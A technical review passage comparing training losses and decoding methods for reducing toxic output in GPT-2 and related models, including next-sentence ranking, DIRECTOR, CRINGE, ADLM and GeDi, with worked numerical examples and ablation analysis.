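Some experiments train GPT-2 to favour the true next sentence without adding a head. In *Improving Neural Story Generation by Targeted Common Sense Grounding*, Mao, Majumder and colleagues (2019) used the probabilities from the token head. They calculated the average log-probability per token for each candidate text and put these averages into the softmax in place of the scores s, a method they call perplexity ranking. Its gradients pass directly through the token head, so training makes the words of the true text more likely and those of the false texts less likely.

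Mao and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 alternately on stories and on 73,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next. The creators of the questions had selected wrong answers that language models rated as plausible. Training on the questions raised accuracy from 59.1% to 63.2% on a separate test, in which the model had to give the sensible ending of a story a lower perplexity than a nonsensical one. Perplexity on human-written stories was almost unchanged, going from 20.79 to 20.78. Mao and colleagues did not measure toxicity.

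They argue that ranking by perplexity guarantees a higher probability of generating sensible text. That holds only for pairs that the model ranks correctly, and it still ranked a wrong answer first on about a quarter of new questions of the kind it had trained on. Ranking one ending above another also doesn't determine how much probability the model gives to everything else it could write, including abuse.

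Nguyen (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, a master's thesis at the University of Melbourne, ran a more direct comparison. Nguyen fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the Harry Potter novels for four passes, once with the language-modelling loss alone and once with each of several added losses. The next-sentence loss used 6,220 pairs of consecutive sentences and as many pairs in which the second sentence came from a random place in the books. It too has no separate head:

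L_next = max(0, perplexity of true pair − perplexity of false pair + margin)

The loss is zero once the true pair's perplexity is lower than the false pair's by at least the margin. The sentence-order loss has the same form, but its false pair is the true pair's two sentences in reverse order.

Nguyen tested consistency by checking how often a model gave the better of two continuations a lower perplexity. One test used 4,607 items from the MultiNLI data set, in which one continuation follows from the first sentence and the other contradicts it. The other test used 1,570 StoryCloze stories, each with a right and a wrong ending. Random guessing would score 50% on both.

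| Smallest GPT-2 | MultiNLI | StoryCloze | Repetition score (top-p, p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 65% | 60% | – |
| Language-modelling loss only | 61% | 59% | 0.010 |
| With next-sentence loss | 63% | 60% | 0.012 |
| With sentence-order loss | 64% | 59% | 0.010 |

Fine-tuning on the novels lowered the model's MultiNLI score by four points, and the next-sentence loss recovered two of them. With this many items, each MultiNLI score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the two-point gain is probably more than sampling noise from the test items. However, Nguyen trained only one model per loss, and another run might give a different result. The one-point gain on StoryCloze is well within the noise.

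Nguyen measured quality by how closely the phrasing of generated text matched that of human text, and diversity by how much the generated texts differed from one another. Sampling settings that improve one tend to worsen the other, so Nguyen compared whole curves of quality against diversity. The models with the next-sentence and sentence-order losses had slightly worse curves than plain fine-tuning. Nguyen nonetheless concludes that the added losses help consistency without harming quality and diversity, which is fair if such a small decline counts as no harm. Repetition hardly changed under any sampling setting.

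The contrast with Mao and colleagues suggests that the choice of false examples matters. They gained four points on story endings using wrong answers chosen for their plausibility, while Nguyen gained at most one using random sentences. But Mao and colleagues also had many more examples, which could explain some or all of the difference.

Nguyen's two losses don't test the TransferTransfo recipe because neither uses a classification head. Nguyen tried separate classification heads for two other tasks, predicting each token's part of speech and its grammatical relation to other words. Both left the MultiNLI score at 61%. Nguyen suggests that GPT-2 had already learned enough grammar in pretraining.

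### Shuffled and masked conversations

Farahani and Johansson (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Multitask Learning to Improve Open Domain Dialogue Systems*, put a classification head on GPT-2, though for somewhat different tasks. They fine-tuned the small and medium versions on PERSONA-CHAT and on DailyDialog, a set of 13,118 everyday conversations. In some conversations, a program had moved messages out of order or replaced some words. They trained the head on one of four tasks: detecting which tokens were out of place, restoring the original order, detecting which words were replacements, or restoring missing words.

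The baseline for each model is a GPT-2 fine-tuned with the same input format but no added task. The table shows the DailyDialog results. BLEU measures how much a generated reply overlaps with the human one, and higher is better.

| Added task | Small: perplexity | Small: BLEU | Medium: perplexity | Medium: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.46 | 1.19 | 10.34 | 2.60 |
| Detect moved messages | 11.45 | 1.11 | 9.96 | 2.39 |
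| Restore message order | 11.61 | 0.98 | 10.19 | 2.07 |
| Detect replaced words | 11.48 | 1.37 | 10.15 | 2.46 |
| Restore missing words | 11.86 | 1.00 | 10.55 | 1.89 |

The results in Farahani and Johansson's table are small and mixed, although they describe the improvements as small but consistent. On the medium model, three of the four tasks lowered perplexity, but all four lowered BLEU. On the small model, only one task lowered perplexity, by about 0.02. On PERSONA-CHAT, the small model's best result was a fall in perplexity from 13.15 to 13.06, less than 1%.

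The detection tasks generally did better than the restoration tasks. Farahani and Johansson attribute this to GPT-2's one-way attention, because a token's representation reflects only the text before it, which is often too little to work out the original word. TransferTransfo avoids this problem by classifying the text only at the end marker.

TransferTransfo, which they also cite as a GPT-2 model that improved on basic GPT-2, was built on the original GPT. It had no ablation, so its results do not show that the next-sentence loss improved anything.

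Neither Nguyen nor Farahani and Johansson measured toxicity. There is even less reason to expect an effect on abuse from the tasks that rely on sentence order than from the next-sentence task. Swapping two sentences leaves the same words in the true and false versions, so a slur appears in both or in neither and cannot help the model tell them apart. The argument about matching the tone of a conversation doesn't apply either, because it depends on false replies taken from other conversations.

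### Next-sentence prediction in BERT

The next-sentence task has performed poorly in BERT, the model that made it popular. BERT learns mainly by filling in masked words, and its designers added next-sentence prediction as a second loss. In *On Losses for Modern Language Models*, Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz (2020) trained versions of BERT with 14 different added losses, using 10 billion tokens for each version, and tested them on GLUE, a group of language-understanding tasks. The average score was 78.8 with masked words alone and 77.5 with next-sentence prediction added. They repeated both versions five times, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0025 after correction for multiple tests).

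To find the cause, they trained a third version on the same split texts as the next-sentence model but without the next-sentence loss. Splitting the texts caused most of the harm, because pairs from different documents leave the model with less continuous text to learn from. When models were trained on the split texts, adding the loss helped with tasks that require logical inference, especially early in training, but the benefit then levelled off. On the other tasks, the loss gave no benefit and may have done some harm.

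TransferTransfo should avoid the splitting problem, because the model still trains on the real conversation followed by the real reply. But Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz note that a model can often solve the next-sentence task through shared words, without understanding how the sentences relate, and this weakness does apply to TransferTransfo. In the driving-test example, a reply about cats and a parrot is easy to reject on topic alone. The probability of the true reply then approaches 1, the slopes approach zero, and the task teaches the model little about tone.

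Harder versions of the task did better. Training the model to tell whether two neighbouring sentences are in the right order scored 79.1, only about one standard deviation above the 78.8 for predicting masked words alone. The best single addition, at 80.3, trained the model to match each sentence with its true successor among many others in the same batch, based on the similarity of their representations. Picking the next sentence is therefore not harmful in itself, and much depends on which sentences the model has to choose between. However, BERT does not write text from left to right and GLUE does not test for abuse, so these scores are evidence about the quality of the training signal but not about toxicity.

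### Abusive replies as the false ones

An experimenter can tie the loss directly to abuse by using abusive replies as the false candidates. In the driving-test example, the true reply would be "Well done, was it your first try?" and the false one "Nobody cares, you idiot." If the insult scores 2.0 and the true reply 0.5, the loss is 1.70 and its slope with respect to the insult's score is 0.82, so the training step pushes that score down.

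This turns the loss into a discrimination loss in the form of a multiple-choice question. The original conversation no longer supplies everything the task needs, because a person or classifier must first decide which replies are abusive.

The true replies also need checking, because if the true reply is abusive too, the model learns to prefer one abusive reply to another. On Reddit threads that end with an offensive comment, the experimenter would have to discard about 30% of the examples for this reason.

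The abusive candidates should also fit the conversation. If they come from unrelated threads, the model can again reject them by topic. If they all contain swearwords, it can reject them by vocabulary, but most of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained no swearwords. The most useful false reply would be an insult that responds to the previous message without swearing, but this kind is also the most expensive to collect.

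With a separate classification head, even this version reaches the text only through the shared parameters. A ranking loss like that of Mao and colleagues would act on the words directly. Suppose that a five-token insult contains a slur to which GPT-2 gives a probability of 0.1%, that the insult and the true reply are tied, and that the ranking counts only the tokens of the replies. The slope with respect to the slur's raw score is then

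0.5 × (1/5) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.1

Under the language-modelling loss, a clean example in the same context gives a slope of only 0.001. One labelled insult would therefore push the slur's score down about a hundred times as hard as one clean reply. The insult's other words, such as "you", are pushed down similarly in their own contexts, so the model could also become less likely to use ordinary words there.

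## What happens when a toxicity classifier is trained inside the generator?

A discrimination loss adds toxicity labels directly to training. Researchers at Meta AI, McGill University and the Mila institute published one such design, DIRECTOR, in 2022. It trains a toxicity classifier on the generator's own layers, then uses the classifier to steer the choice of every word. In tests on a chatbot, DIRECTOR cut unsafe replies by about three-quarters as measured by a classifier, and by a little over half as judged by human raters. It is much less clear how much of this reduction comes from the added loss, because the researchers reported no toxicity result with the classifier switched off.

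### Two heads on the same layers

The classification head in *DIRECTOR* scores every token in the vocabulary at every position, estimating the probability that the text is clean if that token comes next. On the smallest GPT-2, such a head would need 768 × 50,257 weights, or about 39 million, compared with about 1,500 for the two-class head described earlier.

Each raw score s passes through its own sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The token head's probabilities must add up to 1, so one token's probability can rise only if others fall. The sigmoid values don't have this constraint, so in a friendly sentence, nearly every common word can have a value close to 1.

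This design makes the classifier fast to run. FUDGE, an earlier method, steers a generator with a separate classifier that has to run again for each candidate token. In the safety test below, FUDGE took about 2 seconds per reply, DIRECTOR took 0.3 and the plain chatbot took 0.2.

The researchers trained the two heads on different texts. The ordinary text was Reddit conversations. The labelled text was comments from Wikipedia, together with two sets of dialogue from earlier safety research. Training alternates between two kinds of step:

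1. The program draws a batch of ordinary text, computes the language-modelling loss, and adjusts the token head and the shared layers.
2. It draws a batch of labelled text, computes the discrimination loss, and adjusts the classification head and the shared layers.

The joint loss is

L = L_LM + γ L_class

where γ (gamma) plays the part of λ in the earlier formula and L_class is the discrimination loss, computed at each token of the labelled text. The labelled toxic comments enter only this second loss, so training never rewards the token head for predicting them. It does still reward the token head for predicting any abuse in the Reddit text.

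Most labels apply to a whole comment, so every token in a toxic comment gets the label "toxic". In "Nobody cares, you idiot", both "nobody" and "idiot" are labeled toxic. But plenty of clean comments also begin with "nobody", so its score should end up near the share of such comments that are clean. "Idiot" after "you" appears almost only in toxic comments, so its score should be much lower.

A labelled text has only one token at each position, so only one of the head's outputs gets a training signal there. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the other 50,256 would get none. The researchers therefore tried an extra loss term, label normalisation, which penalises the squared distance of all the other outputs from 0.5. If the labels give no information about a token, it then gets a neutral score instead of an arbitrary one.

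### How the classifier changes the next word

To write a reply, DIRECTOR multiplies the outputs of the two heads:

P(token) = P_LM(token) × P_class(token)^γ / Z

P_LM is the token head's probability, P_class is the classification head's estimate that the text is clean, and Z is the number that makes the results add up to 1. At γ = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule:

P(token | context, clean) = P(token | context) × P(clean | context, token) / P(clean | context)

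The denominator is the same for every token, so Z absorbs it. If both heads were perfectly accurate, γ = 1 would reproduce how people continue the context when they write clean text. Higher values give the classifier more weight than Bayes' rule justifies. The γ used in generation can differ from the γ used in training.

Suppose only two candidates are worth considering, an insult and a neutral word. The token head gives the insult a probability of 0.30 and the neutral word 0.20. The classification head gives the insult 0.2 and the neutral word 0.9.

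| γ in generation | Insult: P_LM × P_class^γ | Neutral word: P_LM × P_class^γ | Insult's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.162 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.118 | 0.08% |

Each extra unit of γ divides the odds of the insult by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The safety experiments used γ = 5, so even modest differences between scores are decisive.

P_LM is the same in every row. At γ = 5, the insult's probability falls almost to zero, although the token head still assigns it a higher probability than the neutral word. Running the network without the classification head would therefore give the probabilities in the first row.

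### The safety test

The researchers ran their safety test on BlenderBot, a chatbot with 400 million parameters trained on Reddit conversations. Unlike GPT-2, it processes a message with one stack of layers and generates the reply with another. They sent it toxic comments from Wikipedia, and a separate classifier scored each reply as safe or unsafe. The unmodified chatbot's replies were often toxic too, and sometimes repeated the comment's offensive words. They later repeated the test on a version with 3 billion parameters.

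*DIRECTOR* compares the method with three others that leave the chatbot unchanged and rely on a separate classifier. FUDGE reweights the ten most likely tokens at each step. A reranker picks the best of several finished replies, and PACER combines the two approaches.

| System | Replies scored as safe, 400 million parameters | Replies scored as safe, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified BlenderBot | 60.7% | 56.1% |
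| FUDGE | 62.8% | 59.8% |
| PACER | 73.1% | 71.4% |
| Reranker | 74.6% | 66.6% |
| DIRECTOR with frozen layers | 77.5% | – |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| DIRECTOR with label normalisation | 93.3% | – |

On the smaller chatbot, the share of unsafe replies to toxic messages fell from 39.3% to 9.7%, and to 6.7% with label normalisation. An automatic measure of reply quality in ordinary conversation barely changed. The percentages are shares of single replies, so they are not comparable with toxicity probabilities.

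GPT-2 appears in the DIRECTOR paper only in a test of repetition. The researchers fine-tuned the medium GPT-2 on web text and had it continue passages, always choosing the most likely token, which tends to produce loops. They trained the classification head on labels from a program that marked the tokens in repeated phrases. With DIRECTOR, the repetition score fell from 74.8 to 22.9 (lower is better). DIRECTOR's outputs were also shorter, which leaves less room for repetition. When the researchers fixed the length at 52 tokens, close to plain GPT-2's average of 51, DIRECTOR's score was 36.0.

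The repetition result shows that the design works on GPT-2, but toxicity is a harder target. A program can label repetition without error, and the evidence is always in the text already written. Toxicity labels depend on people's opinions, and a reply can be abusive even if none of its words are abusive elsewhere.

### Human ratings and other scorers

The classifier that scored the replies was trained on the same three data sets as DIRECTOR's classification head, so the two probably share some mistakes. If the labels cause both to miss a certain kind of insult, DIRECTOR will let it through and the scorer will count it as safe. The scorer agrees with human labels on about 94% of Wikipedia comments, but the researchers did not report its accuracy on chatbot replies.

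People rated replies to 150 of the toxic comments. They judged 36% of the unmodified chatbot's replies safe, compared with 71% of DIRECTOR's. They rated DIRECTOR's reply better 67 times and the unmodified chatbot's 17 times, with 66 ties.

With 150 replies, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, so the gain of 35 points is far too large to be chance. It is also slightly bigger than the 30-point gain measured with the scorer. But people still considered 29% of DIRECTOR's replies unsafe, about three times the scorer's figure. The human figure is the better guide to how often such a chatbot would be abusive after a hostile message.

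The form of the training data may explain part of the gap. Most of the labelled comments had no message before them, and the researchers used each one as both the message and the reply. The classification head therefore saw few examples of a reply to somebody else's abuse. A reply that politely agrees with an insult, as DialoGPT's often did, would be hard for the head to catch. In an example from *The CRINGE Loss*, which tested DIRECTOR again, someone sends a message calling another person a pig, and DIRECTOR answers that it is glad it was not the only one who thought so.

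The reranker chose replies using the same classifier that later scored them. A quarter of its choices were still scored as unsafe, presumably because BlenderBot had produced no safe reply to those messages. DIRECTOR can avoid this problem because it acts on each word as it generates the reply. Any bias in the classifier would have helped the reranker at least as much as DIRECTOR, so it probably doesn't explain DIRECTOR's lead over the reranker.

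In the repeat test, *The CRINGE Loss* found that the share of replies the same scorer rated safe rose from 59.4% to 95.2%. The researchers also scored replies with the Perspective API, which rated 77.2% of the unmodified chatbot's replies safe. For DIRECTOR, it rated 97.7% safe on one set of toxic comments and 100% on another. The improvement therefore does not depend on one classifier, though Perspective was evidently more lenient than the human raters in the original study.

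In the repeat test, the researchers trained the token head on text with positive labels, which here means safe text. More training on clean text can by itself make a generator less toxic, as Gehman and colleagues found with GPT-2. Some of the rise to 95.2% may therefore come from the data rather than from the classifier or its loss.

### Does the loss help when the classifier is off?

Setting γ to 0 in generation would leave only the token head, so any improvement over plain BlenderBot would have to come from training. *DIRECTOR* notes that this setting turns the system back into an ordinary language model. The paper varies γ in both training and generation, but its result tables and discussion include no toxicity figure for γ = 0 in generation.

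In the frozen-layer experiment, the researchers first trained the chatbot as usual, then froze the shared layers and the token head and trained only the classification head, so any change had to come from steering. Safe replies rose from 60.7% to 77.5%, about 17 of the 30 points that the full system gained.

Training the shared layers added the other 13 points. It may have made the classifier more accurate, which improved the steering, or it may have made the token head less likely to generate abuse. The researchers favour the first explanation. In preliminary experiments, they found that giving the classifier extra layers, or final layers not shared with the token head, could also improve its accuracy.

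Steering accounted for even more of the gain on GPT-2. With frozen layers, the repetition score fell from 74.8 to 34.3, about four-fifths of the full system's reduction.

The choice of γ also suggests that the token head contributed little. The researchers found that a lower γ in training and a higher one in generation gave safer replies. For the safety test they used 0.1 or 0.2 in training (the paper gives both figures) and 5 in generation. If the loss worked mainly by cleaning up the token head, a heavier weight in training should have helped. This is only weak evidence, because too heavy a weight could also damage the shared layers for both tasks.

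The classification loss changes the token head somewhat. In some experiments, the head's perplexity rose slightly, and the researchers attribute this to the two tasks competing for the same layers. However, perplexity doesn't measure whether abuse became more or less likely.

As with the next-sentence loss, the mathematics doesn't settle the direction either. Let h be the list of numbers that the shared layers produce at some position. For a given slur, the token head computes a raw score z = w · h, and the classification head computes a raw score c = u · h. Here w and u are the lists of weights that the two heads hold for that slur, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose that the slur appears at this position in a comment labelled toxic. The discrimination loss there is −log(1 − σ(c)), and its slope with respect to c is σ(c). If a training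 step shifts h a small distance η against the slope, the token head's score for the slur changes by

Δz = −η γ σ(c) (w · u)

If the other scores stay the same, the step makes the slur less likely when w · u is positive and more likely when it is negative. When w · u is zero, the step does not change the slur's score. The two heads have separate weights, and neither loss contains a term that makes w and u point the same way.

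*The CRINGE Loss* also tested a variant that removes this uncertainty. Its classifier computes c = az + b from the token head's raw score z, so the scale a and offset b are its only added parameters, with no separate weights for each token. Now u = aw, so w · u is a times the sum of the squares of w. This is positive whenever a is positive, so training on a toxic comment lowers the slur's own score. The variant produced 94.4% safe replies, close to the 95.2% for the version with a separate head. The researchers did not report how its token head performed alone, but a lasting effect is most plausible in this version of DIRECTOR.

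### Training the generator to imitate the steered version

Learning to recognise toxic text can make a model more likely to write it. Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* that this happens when a model learns to identify toxicity through standard fine-tuning on a toxic corpus. DIRECTOR avoids the most direct form of this problem by keeping the toxic comments it trains on out of the language-modelling loss.

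Meng and colleagues go further and add a term that acts on the generator's own probabilities. They train a second, smaller network to estimate R, the probability that the finished text will be acceptable if a given token comes next. In the strictest version of their method, they then construct a target distribution q:

q(token) ∝ P(token) × R(token)

This has the same form as DIRECTOR's rule at γ = 1. The difference is that Meng and colleagues use q as a goal for training. Their loss is

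L = L_LM + λ D(P, q)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the generator's probabilities P are from q. In the worked example, the target for the insult would be 25%, and training would pull the token head's own figure down from 60% towards it. As the generator changes, they recalculate q, so the target keeps moving. If the estimates of R stayed at 0.2 and 0.9 and the generator reached 25%, the next target would be 7%, the same as steering with γ = 2. In practice the generator stops somewhere short of the target, because the language-modelling loss pulls it back towards the training text.

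The second network is not used after training. Meng and colleagues found that their model gave less toxic responses than the alternatives they tested and could still identify toxic text about as well as a model with ordinary fine-tuning. A generator can thus keep what it has learned about toxicity without writing more of it. But this required a term that directly changes the probability of each token, which a separate classification head does not provide.

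### Evidence from systems that rewrite toxic sentences

Two groups have tested adding a toxicity loss to generators that don't use the classifier to choose words. Both worked on rewriting, in which a system turns a toxic sentence into a clean one with the same meaning. These systems have an encoder, which reads the whole input, and a decoder, which writes the output. They have to recognise the toxic words in the input, so a toxicity loss has a more obvious use here than in GPT-2, which has no sentence to correct.

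Mukherjee, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Text Detoxification as Style Transfer in English and Hindi*, fine-tuned the multilingual model mBART on 508 pairs of toxic and clean sentences. They compared this model with three versions that each added one classification loss. The first classified the input sentence, using the encoder. The second did the same but reversed the gradient to the encoder, training it to remove information that the classifier could use to detect toxicity. The third classified the output sentence, using the decoder.

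They scored the rewritten sentences with a toxicity classifier and measured their overlap with the original sentences by BLEU.

| Rewriter | English: scored as clean | English: BLEU | Hindi: scored as clean | Hindi: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added loss | 67.4% | 43.1 | 68.4% | 39.6 |
| Loss on the input | 64.0% | 43.7 | 77.2% | 38.5 |
| Loss on the input, gradient reversed | 95.6% | 0.2 | 75.2% | 36.2 |
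| Loss on the output | 75.8% | 44.2 | 79.8% | 39.8 |

In English, the loss on the output raised the share of clean sentences by 8 points without reducing the overlap. This is about three standard errors on 500 test sentences, so sampling noise among the sentences is unlikely to explain it. However, the table gives only one result per version, and another training run might differ. The loss on the input made no clear difference. The 95.6% figure is not useful, because a BLEU of 0.2 means that the output shared almost nothing with the sentence it was supposed to rewrite.

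The Hindi results are more consistently positive but much less reliable, because the toxicity classifier was right only 59.8% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on an even mix of toxic and clean sentences.

Mukherjee and colleagues also had experts rate 50 outputs in each language, but they left out the plain rewriter, so the ratings don't confirm the 8-point gain. In English, they also tried using a classifier to find and delete toxic words, and trained mBART to repair the sentence. This gave 80.6% clean sentences with a BLEU of 44.5. Here too, applying a classifier to the text itself led to a better automatic score than adding its loss to training.

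Voronin, Moskovsky and Sushko (2025) ran a cleaner test in *nikita.sushko at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, an entry in a competition for rewriting toxic text in 15 languages. They added a head to the encoder of mT0, a multilingual model, to label each input token as toxic or neutral. They made the training labels automatically by matching sentences against lists of toxic words. The added loss had the same weight as the rewriting loss, and they removed the head after training, so it could not steer the output.

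The first test of this approach covered Russian, French and Spanish, with 3,400 training pairs per language. The gains were large. In Russian, the average cleanness score rose from 0.59 to 0.87, while similarity to the original sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.76. The second test used all 15 languages and a larger mix of training data, and the benefit vanished. The table shows a combined score, which is higher for sentences that are both clean and close to the original. In the 15-language test it also covers fluency, so scores can only be compared within each test.

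| Language | Three-language test: without the loss | Three-language test: with the loss | 15-language test: without the loss | 15-language test: with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.450 | 0.655 | 0.653 | 0.662 |
| French | 0.633 | 0.726 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Spanish | 0.427 | 0.572 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Average of all 15 | – | – | 0.477 | 0.473 |

Voronin and colleagues suspect that the word lists were incomplete in some languages, which would have made the token labels unreliable. That may be true for some of the new languages, but it doesn't easily explain why the gains in French and Spanish also disappeared. English results worsened too, from 0.578 to 0.549, and gaps in the word list are less likely to be the problem there.

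A simpler explanation is that the loss helps when the rewriter has little else to learn from. With more examples of toxic sentences and their clean versions, mT0 could learn which words to change from the rewriting task alone, and the labels would add little. Voronin and colleagues observed that the loss helped mostly in languages with little pretraining data, which is consistent with this explanation. They left the loss out of their final system.

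## How much does a discrimination loss add when GPT-2 is told which kind of text to write?

Toxicity labels can also go into the generator's input. If each training text is marked "toxic" or "non-toxic", the generator can learn to write differently after each marker, and a developer can then always use the "non-toxic" one. ADLM and GeDi, two systems built on GPT-2, combine such a label with a discrimination loss, and their developers tested each system with and without the loss. In ADLM, removing the loss undid between a fifth and a third of the drop in toxicity. In GeDi, removing it made no clear difference to toxicity. The loss had a much larger effect in a simpler system that doesn't use the toxic label while writing.

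### How ADLM adds a label to a frozen GPT-2

The system that Kwak and colleagues built is the Attribute-Discriminative Language Model, or ADLM. They froze the whole of the smallest GPT-2, including its token head, and added three trainable parts:

- a label embedding, which is one learned list of numbers for "toxic" and another for "non-toxic"
- a projection block, which is a single new transformer layer between GPT-2's last layer and its token head
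- a discriminator, which is a small classification head on top of the projection block

The frozen layers turn a text into one list of numbers per token. The program puts the label's list in front of these and runs them all through the projection block. The block's output goes to the original token head, which computes the next-token probabilities. The discriminator sums the block's output over the whole text and computes one score for each label. The added parts have about 7 million parameters, or 6% of GPT-2.

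The training loss has three parts:

L = L_LM + L_disc + L_EWC

L_LM is the language-modelling loss on online comments, each with its own label in front. ADLM therefore does learn to write toxic comments, which DIRECTOR's token head does not, but it learns to write them after the toxic label. L_disc is the discrimination loss on the same comments. L_EWC is a penalty called elastic weight consolidation:

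L_EWC = (λ/2) × sum of F_j (θ_j − θ*_j)²

Here θ_j is a parameter of the projection block, and θ*_j is its value in a block trained without the discriminator. F_j measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on that parameter. The penalty lets the discrimination loss change the block mainly where this does little damage to next-word prediction. Kwak and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

During training, the projection block receives the correct label along with the text, and the discriminator works from the block's output. If the block copied the label into its output, the discriminator could be right every time, whatever the text contained. Kwak and colleagues do not discuss this shortcut. The loss could still be useful, because a block trained only to predict words can end up ignoring the label when the preceding text makes the next word fairly clear. The discrimination loss penalises this,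 but it has little further effect once the label is easy to recover from the block's output.

### How ADLM chooses each word

To write a word, ADLM runs the projection block twice, once with each label. This gives every token two raw scores, s_clean and s_toxic. The program then computes

Δ = s_clean − s_toxic

If Δ is negative, the token is more typical of toxic text, and its final score is s_clean + αΔ. Otherwise, its final score is s_clean. Kwak and colleagues set α to 4 for GPT-2.

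Suppose that an insult and a neutral word both have a clean score of 2.0, so they are equally likely after the non-toxic label. The neutral word's toxic score is 1.8, so its final score stays at 2.0. If the insult's toxic score is 2.5, its final score drops to 2.0 − 4 × 0.5 = 0, and its share of the two words' combined probability falls from 50% to 12%. If its toxic score is 3.0, its final score is −2.0 and its share is 1.8%.

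Any gap that training opens between the two labels therefore has a much larger effect on the text. The discrimination loss may help by widening these gaps. If it does, using only the clean scores would remove part of its benefit. Kwak and colleagues report in an appendix that toxicity rises as α falls, so the suppression step matters.

ADLM is still fast because the 12 frozen layers run only once per token. It took 5.5 seconds to generate 100 texts, compared with 3.6 for plain GPT-2. *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later used a similar contrast with even fewer added weights. It compares a frozen model's outputs with and without a short learned prompt that brings out toxic text.

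### ADLM without its discriminator

Kwak and colleagues trained ADLM on comments from a public competition on detecting toxicity. They counted a comment as toxic if more than half of its human raters called it toxic, and as non-toxic if none did. This gave 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million non-toxic ones. They then balanced the two classes, which they describe both as giving the toxic comments more weight in the losses and as duplicating them.

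They tested the system on 10,000 RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic, with the standard 25 continuations per prompt. After toxic prompts, toxicity probability was 0.88 for GPT-2 and 0.12 for ADLM. For non-toxic prompts, they also reported results for versions of ADLM with one design element changed. The last two columns below show the share of the full model's improvement over GPT-2 that is lost with each change.

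| Version | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Improvement lost (expected maximum) | Improvement lost (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Full ADLM | 0.22 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Without the discriminator | 0.31 | 0.12 | 31% | 18% |
| Without class balancing | 0.43 | 0.31 | 72% | 61% |
| With all parameters trained | 0.36 | 0.14 | 48% | 23% |

The discriminator accounts for (0.31 − 0.22) / (0.51 − 0.22) = 31% of the reduction in expected maximum toxicity and (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.48 − 0.04) = 18% of the reduction in toxicity probability. Without the discriminator, ADLM still cut toxicity probability by three-quarters, from 0.48 to 0.12, using the labels, the balanced data and, presumably, the suppression step.

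If the ablation used all 5,000 non-toxic prompts, sampling error is not a serious concern, because each toxicity probability has a standard error of at most about 0.7 percentage points. But Kwak and colleagues report only one result for each version, and retraining the same version might produce a different one.

An appendix defines toxicity probability as the share of a prompt's 25 continuations that are toxic, which is not the standard definition. The main results almost certainly use the standard one, because GPT-2's figures exactly match those of Gehman and colleagues. ADLM's average worst score of 0.22 (standard deviation 0.12) is also about what one would expect if 4% of prompts led to a score of 0.5 or more.

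The percentages in the table can add up to more than 100% because the parts depend on one another. For expected maximum toxicity, the three changes lose 31%, 72% and 48% of the improvement, a total of 151%. Class balancing, for instance, directly affects the discrimination loss. With the original data, a discriminator that always predicted "non-toxic" would be right 90% of the time. The toxic label's embedding would also be trained on far fewer examples, which would weaken the contrast during writing. Removing the balancing therefore also removes some of the benefit of the discriminator.

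The discriminator's share of the reduction also depends on the scale used to measure toxicity. By the formula given earlier, toxicity probabilities of 48%, 12% and 4% correspond to 2.6%, 0.51% and 0.16% of single continuations being toxic. Removing the discriminator raises that rate from 0.16% to 0.51%, which undoes only 14% of the reduction. The same change makes toxic continuations about three times as common, which sounds much more important.

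The penalty also complicates the comparison because it limits how far the discrimination loss can move the block. When Kwak and colleagues removed the penalty but kept the discriminator, toxicity probability after toxic prompts fell from 0.12 to 0.08, though perplexity rose. The ablation therefore measures the effect of a discriminator limited by the penalty. Measuring the discriminator's effect on the generator alone would also require runs with the suppression step turned off, both with and without the discriminator, and the published ablation table has none.

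### Why freezing helps ADLM but hurts DIRECTOR

When Kwak and colleagues trained all of ADLM's parameters, toxicity probability was 0.14, more than three times as high as when they froze GPT-2. Freezing had the opposite effect in DIRECTOR, where it lowered the share of safe replies from 90.3% to 77.5%.

The frozen versions of DIRECTOR and ADLM differ in which parts remain trainable. In the frozen DIRECTOR, only the classification head could learn, and *DIRECTOR* found that this single linear layer made a weaker classifier. ADLM's trainable projection block gives its discriminator an extra layer, which can combine information from the whole text so far. The block lies between the frozen layers and the token head, so the discrimination loss can still change what the model writes.

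That explains why ADLM can work with GPT-2 frozen, but not why training everything did worse. One likely reason is that ADLM trains on toxic comments with the language-modelling loss. If all 12 original layers can change, they learn from those comments too, and because both labels rely on the same layers, some of the abuse could carry over into the clean predictions. With GPT-2 frozen, the toxic comments can change only the added parts. The risk is smaller for DIRECTOR because its labelled toxic comments never enter the language-modelling loss.

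Another possible explanation is that settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data suit a block of 7 million parameters better than a network of 131 million. Kwak and colleagues did not test either explanation.

### How GeDi steers GPT-2 with a second model

In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) used a smaller model, the guide, to steer an unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. They gave the label only to the guide, a medium GPT-2 with about 345 million parameters, which they trained on comments with a toxic or non-toxic label in front.

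The guide is a language model, but Bayes' rule turns it into a classifier. If the two labels are equally common,

P(clean | text) = p(text | clean) / [p(text | clean) + p(text | toxic)]

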